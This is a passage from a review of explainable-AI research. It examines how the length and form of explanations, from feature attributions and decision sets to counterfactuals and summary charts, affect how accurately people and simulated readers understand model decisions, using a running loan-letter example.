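| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Corrupted data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

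The agents were far more accurate than the people throughout, but the large differences between explanations followed the same pattern in both groups. LIME stood out on the furniture question, and SHAP and GAM stood out on the corrupted data. The smaller differences were less consistent. On the furniture question, people did slightly better with no explanation than with SHAP or GAM, while the agent did slightly better with SHAP or GAM than with no explanation. Chen and colleagues warn against reading anything into such small differences.

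An agent receives both "income" and "SEG_4" as columns of numbers and doesn't read the labels, so it would do equally well with either of Dina's letters. If the bank's software always swapped debt and years employed, the agent would learn to swap them back, but an applicant would believe the letter. Chen and colleagues accept that their method can't show whether an explanation is faithful, and they advise researchers to check that separately.

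The agent is also a poor guide to how complex people will find an explanation. In the corrupted-data task, Chen and colleagues varied the number of cases the agent received for each question. Each case came with its own SHAP explanation. The agent's accuracy rose from 63.2% with one case to 84% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred. A person given a hundred lists of attributions would probably give up, so the human participants saw scatter plots that summarised a thousand cases.

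In pilot studies of the furniture question, participants struggled when each item had three or more features, so Chen and colleagues cut the number to two for the final study. This was sensible, but it means that agents and people agreed on that question after the researchers had removed the complexity most likely to make their answers differ. Chen and colleagues say that an agent's accuracy deserves less weight when the explanation is complex, and that SimEvals should inform user studies, not replace them.

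### Language models as readers

A language model can read labels, and its answers might point out that SEG_4 is unexplained. This makes it a more natural substitute for a human reader than Chen and colleagues' agents. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study that compared counterfactual with causal explanations, using seven language models as the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions. How closely they matched people depended on the model, whether it had a memory of earlier questions, and how variable its answers were.

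*ConSim* (2025) builds on that result and uses language models to test explanations made of higher-level concepts. Some explanations could draw on 500 concepts, and *ConSim* left out the unimportant ones to keep the prompt simple. The paper describes its simulated users as an approximation that lets researchers run much larger experiments and decide which user studies to fund, not as a replacement for real people.

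Later work that uses a language model in place of human readers first checks the model against people. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) compares how often GPT-4 Turbo agrees with human annotators with how often the annotators agree with one another. This comparison is sensible because a model can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has people repeat part of the test given to its simulated readers, with instructions to predict the AI's answer rather than give their own.

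A language model that agrees with one group of people may not agree with another. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compares language models with 38 participants, mostly researchers and students, of whom 22 had a master's degree and ten a doctorate. A model that matched these participants perfectly could still be poor at predicting how refused loan applicants read a letter.

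Outside explainable AI, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it did not accurately simulate the participants' behaviour. Gröner and Chiou noticed hints of bias and a lack of depth in its writing and judgements. They present this as a case study of the difficulties and draw no general conclusion about simulated participants.

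To substitute for people in a test of complexity, a language model has to fail where they fail. But it can take in a forty-line letter at once and doesn't get bored or lose count the way an applicant does. Models newer and more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o may be worse substitutes, because they would handle long explanations that people can't follow even better. A researcher could give people and models the same letters at several lengths and see whether their errors increase at the same point.

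*CoAX* (2026) simulates readers with a cognitive model, a program that imitates how people reason about explanations. In experiments with data on wine quality, showing more attributes of each wine made the simulated readers less accurate when they had no explanation, but not when they had feature attributions. If real readers behave the same way, the number of features alone won't predict how well they do.

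## What happens to users when an explanation grows

In a few experiments, researchers have enlarged an explanation and measured the effect on readers. Lage, Chen and colleagues ran six of these experiments in the second half of 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reported them in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They had previously called for such experiments on sparsity.

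### Rules about aliens

The explanations were *decision sets*, which are lists of separate IF-THEN rules. Participants read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe version, the system had learned which foods each alien wanted in which circumstances, such as on a weekend or when laughing. In the clinical version, it had learned which drugs suited which symptoms. The rules had the same logical structure in both versions, but the clinical version had higher stakes because a bad prescription can kill. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens and every question concerned a new one, so they had to work from the rules.

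The rules were the whole system, so they were perfectly faithful to it, and anyone who read them correctly understood the model. This makes the experiments unusually easy to interpret.

Each participant answered three types of question. They chose a meal or drug that fitted the rules (forward simulation), checked one the researchers proposed (verification), and judged whether the proposal would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed (counterfactual simulation).

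Lage and colleagues made the rules more complex in several ways and tested each on separate groups of people. One pair of experiments varied size, with 2, 5 or 10 rules and 2 or 5 terms after each THEN. Another pair varied the number of cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that can recur in the rules, from 1 to 5. The researchers either named each combination and defined it on its own line, or wrote out its conditions wherever they applied. In the last pair, the facts about the alien appeared between 2 and 5 times in the rules, so more rules looked relevant at first glance.

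Participants took about 6 seconds longer to answer for each extra chunk and about 1 second for each extra line. Repetition had no significant effect. Participants also rated the questions as harder, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for each extra chunk and about 0.05 for each extra line. Lage and colleagues warn that the ratings may partly reflect pay, because the fee was fixed at $3 and slower questions meant a lower hourly rate.

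According to the technical report by Lage and colleagues, participants needed every chunk to reach the right answer, so each extra chunk added a step to their reasoning, but they could skim past many of the extra lines because those rules didn't apply to the alien. Counting the chunks or lines on the page misses this difference, and it would be wrong to conclude that one chunk is generally as demanding as six lines.

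### Accuracy stayed level, for the people who remained

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This is the study's most striking result, but two features of the design made it likely.

The first is the instructions. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and set no time limit, so someone who found ten rules harder than two could take longer and still get the answer right. In early trials with a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people guessed rather than risk giving no answer. The technical report predicts that time pressure would turn the delays into mistakes. An applicant reading a letter at home usually has the extra time, but a loan officer with forty files to finish may not.

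The screening matters even more. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367. To be included, a participant had to get every question right in one of two rounds of three practice questions. The researchers also dropped six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. They were strict because real users would normally have some training, and because some Mechanical Turk workers click through a task to collect the fee. But the practice questions also removed people who were trying and couldn't follow the rules. These people are the most likely to make more mistakes as the rules get longer, and a bank that sends explanations to refused applicants doesn't screen them out.

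Accuracy may also have fallen a little. With each extra term after THEN, the odds of a correct answer dropped by about 13% in the clinical version and 11% in the recipe version. If 90% of answers were right with two terms, about 86% would be right with five. Neither drop was statistically significant (p = 0.011 and p = 0.077, respectively). The researchers were testing 66 effects, so they used a threshold of about 0.0008 to limit false positives, and a test that strict could easily have missed a modest effect. The estimated effects of adding lines were close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive.

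The type of question made much more difference than the length of the rules. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people got significantly fewer of them right in five of the six experiments.

### The paper's text swaps the two domains

The published paper is inconsistent about where length affected response time. According to its text, the number of lines and the number of terms had significant effects only in the recipe version. According to its table of results, they had significant effects only in the clinical version, where both p-values are below 0.0001, compared with 0.0032 and 0.0378 in the recipe version.

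The table is almost certainly right, because its recipe column matches the figures in an earlier workshop paper by Lage and colleagues (2018), which covers only the recipe experiments. The published text also swaps the domains in at least three other places, including its report that people found written-out chunks easier than named ones only in the recipe version. Switching "recipe" and "clinical" in those passages corrects them.

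The mistake changes little for a designer, because each line added 1.2 seconds in the clinical version and 1.0 second in the recipe version. The domains differ mainly in whether nearly the same effect passed a strict threshold.

### A pilot in which accuracy did change

Mostly the same team had run a simpler version a year earlier, with only verification questions. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people and kept 452 for the analysis. The table compares the change in response time, in seconds, across the two studies. An asterisk marks effects that are significant after correcting for the number of tests.

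| Change to the rules | 2018, clinical | 2018, recipe | 2019, clinical | 2019, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3* | +3.8* | +1.2* | +1.0 |
| One more term after THEN | +1.7 | +1.3 | +2.4* | +1.6 |
| One more chunk | +4.6* | +8.4* | +6.0* | +5.9* |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −11.8* | −15.3* | −13.0* | −7.9* |
| One more repetition | +2.1 | +2.4* | +1.9 | +0.9 |

All the effects run in the same direction in both studies, and chunks add a lot of time in each. An extra line added more than three seconds in the pilot but only about one second in the later study, so estimates of reading time based on a rule count would differ greatly depending on which study was used.

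The studies disagree about accuracy. In the pilot's clinical version, people made significantly more mistakes as the number of lines grew, and significantly fewer as the number of chunks grew. The recipe results pointed the same way but were not significant after correction. The loss was about 1.7 percentage points per line in the clinical version, or 14 points between two lines and ten. (Narayanan and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as logistic regression weights, which would imply a far smaller loss. But a logistic weight that small couldn't have been significant with fewer than 900 answers, so the figures are probably proportions.)

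It is odd that more chunks would make people more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that difficult material may push people to think more slowly and carefully, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't test this. The 2019 study found no such benefit, and its estimates for chunks were slightly negative, so I would not rely on the accuracy gain.

The fall in accuracy with length is more believable, and the screening may help explain why it disappeared in the later study. The pilot excluded a quarter of its participants. The later study excluded 59%, and its practice round also included the harder counterfactual questions. The pilot therefore kept more of the people who might make mistakes on a long list. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

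### Naming a concept made it slower to use

Participants in all four chunk experiments answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the researchers wrote the conditions out in full than when they used named chunks. Both teams had expected the chunks to save time by replacing repeated conditions, as the bank's "overstretched" could replace two.

One reason may be that readers have to look up a defined term on a second line. To apply a rule about overstretched applicants, they have to find the definition of "overstretched", check whether the applicant meets it and return to the rule. If the rule itself lists the conditions, they can check them there.

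The definitions were also arbitrary. In one of the pilot's examples, an alien counted as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing. Nobody could guess this, and the word's ordinary meaning interfered. The next question had a new alien with new rules, so unlike Miller's Morse code learners, participants got no practice that could turn the term into a single unit.

The result is good evidence against inventing terms for a letter that somebody will read once. It doesn't show that a loan officer would be slower with "overstretched" after using the word every day for a year. Lage and colleagues recommend testing familiar concepts, and concepts that recur more often, before drawing that conclusion.

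### Two features or eight

Readers can skip any parts of the alien rules that don't apply, but they have to consider every feature in a formula that adds up contributions, like the bank's loan model, because each one affects the total.

Size affected accuracy as well as effort in one study of models that predict apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) studied models with either two or eight features, and varied whether participants could see how the model worked. Lage and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people simulated the model less accurately when it was longer or when its workings were hidden. Narayanan and colleagues note that this was so even when people had seen many examples.

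The two models are useful for such a comparison because they were about equally accurate. On the twelve test apartments for which the researchers list errors, the two-feature model missed the actual price by an average of about $218,000, and the eight-feature model by about $216,000. The six extra features made almost no difference on these apartments, so a designer choosing between these two models could use the shorter one and lose little accuracy. Many real choices are harder, because dropping features usually makes a model less accurate.

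The same list shows that simulating a model well is not enough to catch its mistakes. One apartment had an actual price of $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000, and the eight-feature model $1,099,550. A participant who had mastered the two-feature model would predict exactly the same figure and score full marks for simulation. They would also need to know something about apartments to notice that the figure was far too high.

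### The same rules in another layout

Format can change how hard an explanation is to use when its content stays the same. In a study of credit scoring that Lage and colleagues cite, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people were more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats they tried, and preferred them. A decision table for the bank's rule would look like this:

| Debt | Late payments | Decision |
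|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or less | Any number | Accept |
| Above $20,000 | Fewer than two | Accept |
| Above $20,000 | Two or more | Refuse |

The table has the same content as the three written rules and the small tree described earlier. Counting rules or leaves gives 3 for each format, so the count can't reflect any advantage the table has. However, Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study in which people playing games preferred trees.

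Another result they cite suggests why layout might affect accuracy. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list. In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, so you have to rule out the first nine rules before you can use the tenth. In a decision set, you can go straight to the rule that fits. Two explanations with ten rules each can therefore require very different amounts of work.

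### Rules against weights

The most recent of these experiments varies both the form and the complexity of the explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

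The explanations were global. One group saw weights, which they could multiply by the attributes and add up, much as in the loan formula. Another saw rules, shown as a decision tree. A hybrid group saw weights on some trials and rules on others. Low-complexity explanations used a tree of depth 2 or a formula with three attributes, and high-complexity ones used a tree of depth 3 or a formula with all six.

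Participants first predicted 40 of the network's decisions, learning the actual decision after each one. Then, in 40 counterfactual trials, they had to change one attribute just enough to flip the network's decision. They could see the explanation in half of these trials. The researchers chose the test cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. A complexity score would need to be tested in roughly this way.

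Complexity had no significant effect on either task, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues left it out of the rest of their analysis. But the range of complexity was narrow. A tree of depth 3 requires answering only one more question than a tree of depth 2, and six weights are far fewer than forty. With a minimum of only 20 people per condition, the study could also have missed a modest effect. As in the alien experiments, the researchers screened out many people beforehand, here 300 who failed questions about the tutorial.

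The form of the explanation mattered more. With the rules on the screen, people predicted the network's decisions correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. With the rules hidden, they were correct 63.9% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. The weights group and the hybrid group did about as well with the explanation hidden as with it visible.

Neither rules nor weights were better overall. When users could see the explanation, they scored 78.7% with rules and 65.6% with weights on the mushroom data. On the wine data, they scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules when the explanation was hidden. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the mushroom data suited a tree better because its relationships were less linear.

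The counterfactual task was harder. For wine, people flipped the network's decision on 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. Every participant had an explanation for half of the trials and also learned from feedback, so the results allow a comparison between explanations but can't show how well people would have done without one.

### What the readers were doing

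To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while they used the explanations. Some students shown weights did approximate sums, usually ignoring the small terms. Others remembered which attributes pushed towards which type, looked at whether each value was high or low, and formed an impression without calculating. We can call this strategy rough weighing. Students shown rules followed the tree from the top, comparing one value at a time with its threshold.

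The researchers then built CoXAM, a cognitive model that imitates these strategies. For somebody doing approximate sums, it calculates how clear the answer is:

$$e = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|}$$

Here $w_r$ is the weight of attribute $r$ and $x_r$ is its value. If all the terms have the same sign, $e$ is 1. If they nearly cancel out, $e$ is close to 0, and the simulated reader takes longer and makes more mistakes.

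We can apply this to the loan model by treating the starting score of 4 as another term. Ben's terms are 4, −7, −1, −1 and −1, which add up to −6, so $e$ is 6/14, or 0.43. For the applicant refused because of debt alone, the terms are 4 and −5, so $e$ is 1/9, or 0.11. That applicant's letter had the lowest possible entropy and the highest possible Gini index, but the decision is much harder than Ben's for CoXAM's reader to predict, because the score is so close to zero.

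CoXAM also has a memory, in which facts are easier to recall when they have been used often and recently. It stores each weight as one item, but a tree needs several items for every question: the attribute, the threshold and where each answer leads. Getting through three questions to the final label takes about ten successful recalls. If a reader has a 90% chance of recalling each item, the chance of recalling all ten is about 35%. A reader who forgets one of six weights still has the other five. This would explain why people did worse when the rules disappeared but not when the weights did. It also implies that a deeper tree should be harder to remember, so it is a little surprising that the experiment found no effect of depth.

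The simulated reader chooses a strategy by weighing its accuracy against its cost in time:

$$V = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma T$$

$T$ is the time the strategy takes, and $\gamma$ is how much the reader minds spending a second. In the wine simulations with the explanation visible, rough weighing was 75.5% accurate and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree was 72.1% accurate and took 8.7 seconds. The tree is the better choice for anyone who would give up about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. CoXAM did mostly choose the tree in the hybrid condition.

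The simulations also suggest that the number of attributes doesn't show how hard the arithmetic is. Both datasets had six attributes, but the wine values were larger and harder to add mentally. Approximate sums were right 62.7% of the time for mushrooms but 48.1% for wine, which is no better than guessing. Rough weighing was right 73.3% of the time for wine, because it needs no arithmetic.

On counterfactual questions, people given rules took the shortcut of repeating their last change on about 43% of trials, by CoXAM's estimate, although it seldom worked. The explanation itself also caused failures. When simulated readers of the wine tree moved an attribute across one of its thresholds, they flipped the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. They had often understood the explanation and still failed to change the network's decision, because the tree's thresholds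 differed from the network's. An explanation that agrees with a model on 90% of cases can be a poor guide to which changes would alter the model's prediction.

Across the twelve combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility, CoXAM's average accuracy correlated with that of participants at 0.91 for forward simulation and 0.72 for counterfactuals. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues had already tuned the model to each participant's answers. The strategy percentages are also CoXAM's inferences, since nobody asked the 340 participants how they had reasoned. The researchers present the model as a way to form hypotheses before a user study, which seems appropriate.

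### When extra complexity causes mistakes

In the alien experiments, time and perceived difficulty increased with almost every kind of growth in the explanation, most steeply when readers had to use the added material. The effect on accuracy is less predictable, which could be due to differences between the studies.

Experiments differ in how they score answers. Someone simulating the price model has to name a price, so leaving out a minor feature makes the answer measurably worse. In a yes-or-no task, the same mistake often doesn't change the answer. If the original loan applicant forgets that income added a point, they get a total of −4 instead of −3 and still correctly predict a refusal. Experiments with yes-or-no answers will therefore tend to find smaller effects of complexity, even when readers make just as many errors in working out the answer.

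The effect of a longer explanation also depends on whether readers can skip the additions. A reader has to consider all eight features in a sum but can ignore most of a list of ten separate rules. The more of an explanation a question makes people use, the more chances they have to make a mistake. Test conditions matter too. Unlimited time, a visible explanation and participants who have passed a quiz all help keep accuracy high, and the 2019 alien study had all three. Removing the explanation from view was enough to lower accuracy by 11 to 15 points for people who had relied on rules.

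An applicant who receives the bank's forty-line letter will probably still find the feature that counted most against them, though slowly. They are much more likely to make a mistake when adding up all forty numbers.

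## When simple explanations are misunderstood or leave out too much

The applicant would have much less arithmetic to do with a shorter letter, but the bank can cut too much. Suppose it sends the original applicant only the two largest numbers, debt −5 and late payments −2, both of which are correct. This letter has half as many features as the four-line version, and its entropy falls from 1.15 to 0.60.

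One applicant reads the letter and wonders whether working overtime would help. The letter doesn't mention income, so they can't tell, but at least they know they're missing information they need.

Another applicant checks the sum. The average score is 4, and 4 − 5 − 2 is −3, which is the score the model gave, so this applicant concludes that income and years employed, which the letter left out, made no difference. In fact income added a point and years employed subtracted one, so the two cancelled out. The applicant now believes that a better-paid job wouldn't help, and is more confident of this because the total matches, but with an income of $52,000 the score would have been zero and the bank would have accepted.

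### The truth and the whole truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two properties that an explanation can lose when it is simplified. *Soundness* is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system, which is close to faithfulness. *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation covers. The two-line letter is sound but incomplete. The bank's rule is less sound, because it describes a two-condition test that the model doesn't apply.

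One study used a music recommender that worked in two steps. Each participant named five artists, and the system searched 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar tastes, then picked 20 more artists that those people played. Next, it combined votes from 100 decision trees to predict which of these artists' songs the participant would like, using features such as tempo and loudness.

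Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers varied soundness by explaining the choice with a sample of the system's 100 decision trees, one tree that approximated all 100, or a tiny tree that used a single feature. They varied completeness by changing how many of the similar listeners they showed, and by giving some groups a certainty figure or a flow chart of the whole process. Everyone received a full list of the features the system could use.

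Participants' scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the system:

| How the song choice was explained | What else the group received | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the real trees | 15 listeners, certainty, flow chart | Three of the top four |
| One feature | 15 listeners, certainty, flow chart | Second-highest average |
| One approximate tree | 10 listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest |
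| Sample of the real trees | 5 listeners | Among the lowest |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the middling ones to work best. The opposite happened.

The best evidence for completeness comes from comparing the two groups that saw the real trees. The group that also got the flow chart and the other additions had most of the best scores, while the group without them had some of the worst. Soundness seems to have helped too, since people scored better with the real trees than with the single feature when everything else was the same. The paper still concludes that completeness matters more, partly because, as soundness increased, fewer people understood how the system chose artists. That trend is hard to interpret because the least sound explanations all had the highest level of completeness.

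Completeness helped, but not just by making the explanation longer. The certainty figure and the flow chart both made the explanation more complete, but only the flow chart seems to have taught people much. Just two people mentioned the certainty figure, once each. People seldom consulted the flow chart, but those who did were more likely to describe the process correctly than those who consulted any other sheet.

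The scoring may also have put the group with one approximate tree at a disadvantage. The researchers counted it as a mistake to say that the system follows a single path through a decision tree, but this group's explanation showed it doing that. Some low scores may therefore come from people who understood the explanation and were misled by it about how the system works.

The participants whose explanations were simplified to a single feature, which reduced soundness, gave the three lowest ratings for trust, and one of them couldn't see why the explanation kept returning to loudness. Kulesza and colleagues also report that very low soundness increased mental demand, so simplification didn't reduce the workload. But these participants thought the explanations were well worth the effort, and the researchers suggest reducing soundness before completeness for users who won't read a full explanation.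 That may be reasonable for songs, but it is riskier for loans, where an applicant might pay off debts because of a rule the model doesn't follow.

The study also gave an early example of people filling gaps with assumptions. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although the full list of features lay on the table. One had read the list several times before asking whether the computer took lyrics into account. A complete explanation evidently doesn't prevent such assumptions, at least when the relevant page is one of several.

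With only four or five people per group, one unusual participant could change a group's average considerably. The researchers describe the study as qualitative, and it is more useful for generating hypotheses than for measuring how much completeness helps.

### How much detail people say they want

Some surveys have found that people prefer more detail. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson as finding that larger models can be more interpretable. However, the survey's abstract reports a negative correlation between complexity and understandability for at least one of its two datasets, so larger models were at most sometimes preferred. The survey also found that people considered decision trees more understandable than rules. These are judgements about how understandable a model seems, and people can misread a tree they find clear.

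In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) looked for the best number of features to include in an explanation. They asked 280 people online to rate explanations of a credit risk model. One group saw plain explanations, which listed the main reasons for a prediction, another saw counterfactuals, and a third saw more complicated counterfactuals of the form "even if X were different, but Y were different, the prediction would be the same". The explanations mentioned one, two or three features.

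People rated explanations with two or three features as understandable in more than 80% of answers, compared with under 75% for one feature. Two features scored slightly higher than three. People rated the explanations as sufficiently detailed in about 35% of answers for one feature, 50% for two and 60% for three. They therefore found the third feature useful even though it made the explanation seem slightly harder to understand.

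The peak at two features is less reliable than it looks, because no single type of explanation clearly peaked there. Plain explanations seemed more understandable with each added feature, ordinary counterfactuals stayed about the same, and "even if" explanations seemed less understandable as they grew. The average for one feature also covers a different mix of explanations, since it includes no "even if" explanations, which need at least two features.

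The percentages aren't quite consistent either. When Liedeker and colleagues break the answers down by both type and number of features, the best combinations reach only about 75%, which is too low to produce an average above 80%. They call the results preliminary, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

Most importantly, participants answered the question "Is the provided explanation understandable?" but were never tested on what they had understood. The applicant who thinks income made no difference might well answer "Definitely YES". Huysmans and colleagues, whom Liedeker and colleagues cite, did test people in a 2011 study and found that larger representations lowered both accuracy and confidence. This doesn't contradict the ratings, because people can want more detail and still make more mistakes with it.

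### Asking about what isn't there

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how often readers notice that an explanation doesn't answer a question. They recruited 200 people in the UK, about four in five of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants imagined a home health system that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. The researchers limited the measurements to seven, partly because of Miller's figure of seven items in working memory, although Miller objected to uses of the figure similar to this one.

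About half of the participants worked with a decision tree, and the rest with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the loan model does. Both models are simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could make sure the explanations were exact. Any false conclusions participants drew were therefore not caused by unfaithful explanations.

Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and person:

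- The *whole model*, as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights.
- A *feature importance* chart, with a bar for how much the model relies on each measurement in general. Unlike a feature attribution, it doesn't concern one person or show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.
- A *two-feature chart*, which the researchers call a decision surface. It maps how one person's prediction would change if two measurements changed and the rest stayed the same.
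- A *counterfactual*, which is a sentence giving the smallest change to two measurements that would reverse the prediction.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the importance chart for the tree showed that the model ignored insulin, but not whether a higher BMI would increase the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

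An importance chart could mislead a loan applicant. Suppose Dina owes less than average, and her debt added a point to her score. If the bank sends her a chart in which debt has the longest bar, she may conclude that her debt counted against her.

In the table, "stated" means the explanation is enough to answer the question. The ratings show how much higher or lower each explanation was rated than the whole model on a seven-point scale.

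| Explanation | Stated questions right | Unstated questions right | Easy to understand | Sufficiently detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature chart | 85% | about 24% | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% | 0 | 0 |

(The approximate figures come from the paper's regression coefficients, because its text gives an exact percentage only for the counterfactual. The same calculation reproduces the published percentages for the stated questions.)

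Participants were bad at noticing gaps in the explanations. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time, and only the counterfactual group of answers did better. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions. They chose it an estimated 28% of the time when it was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two cases apart.

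### Were the easy explanations really the misleading ones?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that easier-to-understand explanations are also easier to over-interpret. The results for the two charts support this, since participants found the charts easiest to understand and did best on questions about the information they stated, but noticed missing information less often than with the counterfactual explanation.

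In the decision tree version, the two-feature chart and the counterfactual both concerned glucose and BMI, and both came with the same unstated claim, that these two were the most influential of the seven measurements. Neither explanation shows whether that is true, but people were more willing to judge the claim from the chart than from the counterfactual. Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the cause, in which people assume that a feature which affects the prediction must also be the most important one. Ordinary conversation may encourage the same mistake, because a person who gives two reasons for a decision usually means the main two.

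The whole model fits the pattern less well, because people found it by far the hardest to understand but over-interpreted it almost as much as the charts. Neither chart was significantly worse than the whole model on the unstated questions, and only the counterfactual was significantly better. The claim that easier explanations mislead more therefore depends largely on the counterfactual, one of the four explanation types.

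The study also did not find that better readers were more prone to over-interpret. People did about equally badly on questions about unstated information regardless of their scores on questions about stated information (p = 0.10), so understanding what was stated gave little protection against over-interpreting.

Participants noticed gaps somewhat more often with logistic regression than with the decision tree, which used only three of the seven measurements. Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that people over-interpret models that look simple. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and the two models also differed in form.

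### A short sentence that people found hard

The counterfactual is the clearest case where brevity didn't help. It was one sentence about two measurements, while the importance chart could show seven. Yet people rated the counterfactual harder to understand and got fewer stated questions right. They also thought it gave less detail than any other explanation. Including the questions, participants spent an average of 2.94 minutes on it, only slightly less than the 3.16 minutes they spent on the whole model.

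Some of the difficulty may come from the questions. Suppose the bank's counterfactual letter adds that reducing the debt to $16,000 is the smallest reduction that would have changed the decision. To answer whether reducing it to $20,000 would have been enough, the applicant has to infer that it wouldn't, because that is a smaller reduction. The counterfactual questions in the study needed this kind of inference, whereas participants could answer some questions about the importance chart just by looking at the length of a bar.

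Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the statements differed between explanations, but argue that this hardly affected the results because people did about equally well on the true and false versions of each statement. But both versions are about the same explanation, so comparing them can't show that questions about different explanations were equally hard. The 53% figure is good evidence that a brief explanation can be difficult to use, but weaker evidence that counterfactuals are harder than importance charts in general.

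### Confident for the wrong reason

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated questions, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, for all four explanations. But on unstated questions, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that the information was missing. This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and the whole model, but not for the two-feature chart or the counterfactual.

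A chart can make readers rightly confident about what it shows and wrongly confident about what it leaves out. Asking them how sure they are won't reliably reveal which confidence is justified. This goes beyond the general overconfidence that Chromik and colleagues found when they tested for an illusion of explanatory depth.

The answer options may also have contributed to the reversal. In the test that Small and colleagues proposed, participants could choose "don't know" as well as "can't say", but here they had only "cannot infer". Participants who were unsure might have chosen it and been right by luck, which would lower the average confidence of the correct group. This probably explains little of the result, because Xuan and colleagues found that unconfident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (1.95 times instead of 1.88).

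The study leaves open whether telling readers about the gaps would help. The researchers doubt it would be enough, because the things an explanation doesn't settle are practically endless. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) instead propose pairing explanations that cover each other's gaps.

### Reasons with nothing in them

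The applicant who wondered about overtime knew that the letter was missing something. But an explanation can leave out everything useful and still sound complete, as the placebic explanations did in Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment of December 2025. People who practised with those explanations made larger errors in the test than people who practised with useful ones.

The useful explanations connected the facts of a case to the best age for claiming benefits, and the placebic ones did not. For a married couple with short lifespans, the placebic text said that the best ages would get the couple the most money, and that earnings-based benefit, age and lifespan all played a part. The useful text explained that, because both would die early, they should claim early to collect more years of payments. Although the placebic text was true, only the useful text gave readers reasoning they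 could apply to the next couple.

Length would not have distinguished the placebic (useless) explanations from the useful ones. In the three pairs of examples printed in the paper, choosing the shorter text would mean picking the placebic explanation once (14 words against 16) and the useful one twice (19 against 33, and 45 against 53).

The two groups were also similarly satisfied with the software agent, although their averages only just met the usual statistical standard for equivalence (p = 0.048). People's satisfaction with the agent had no clear relationship to how well they did in the test (r = −0.07, where a negative figure means that more satisfied people made smaller errors).

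Another rating did correlate with test performance, with people who thought the explanations had helped them understand making smaller errors (r = −0.32). But the average rating wasn't significantly higher for the useful explanations (p = 0.091), and the researchers couldn't establish that the two groups' ratings were equivalent. Like the ratings of the practice session, these ratings may partly reflect how well people had done.

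The placebic explanations don't seem to have planted false beliefs. In the test, the error of the group that received them was equivalent, to within half a year, to that of the group that received no explanations. So the placebic explanations failed to inform people, unlike the explanations that Xuan and colleagues found people over-interpreted. They also didn't make people happier with the practice session than having no explanations did, contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues had expected.

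### Did length make the difference?

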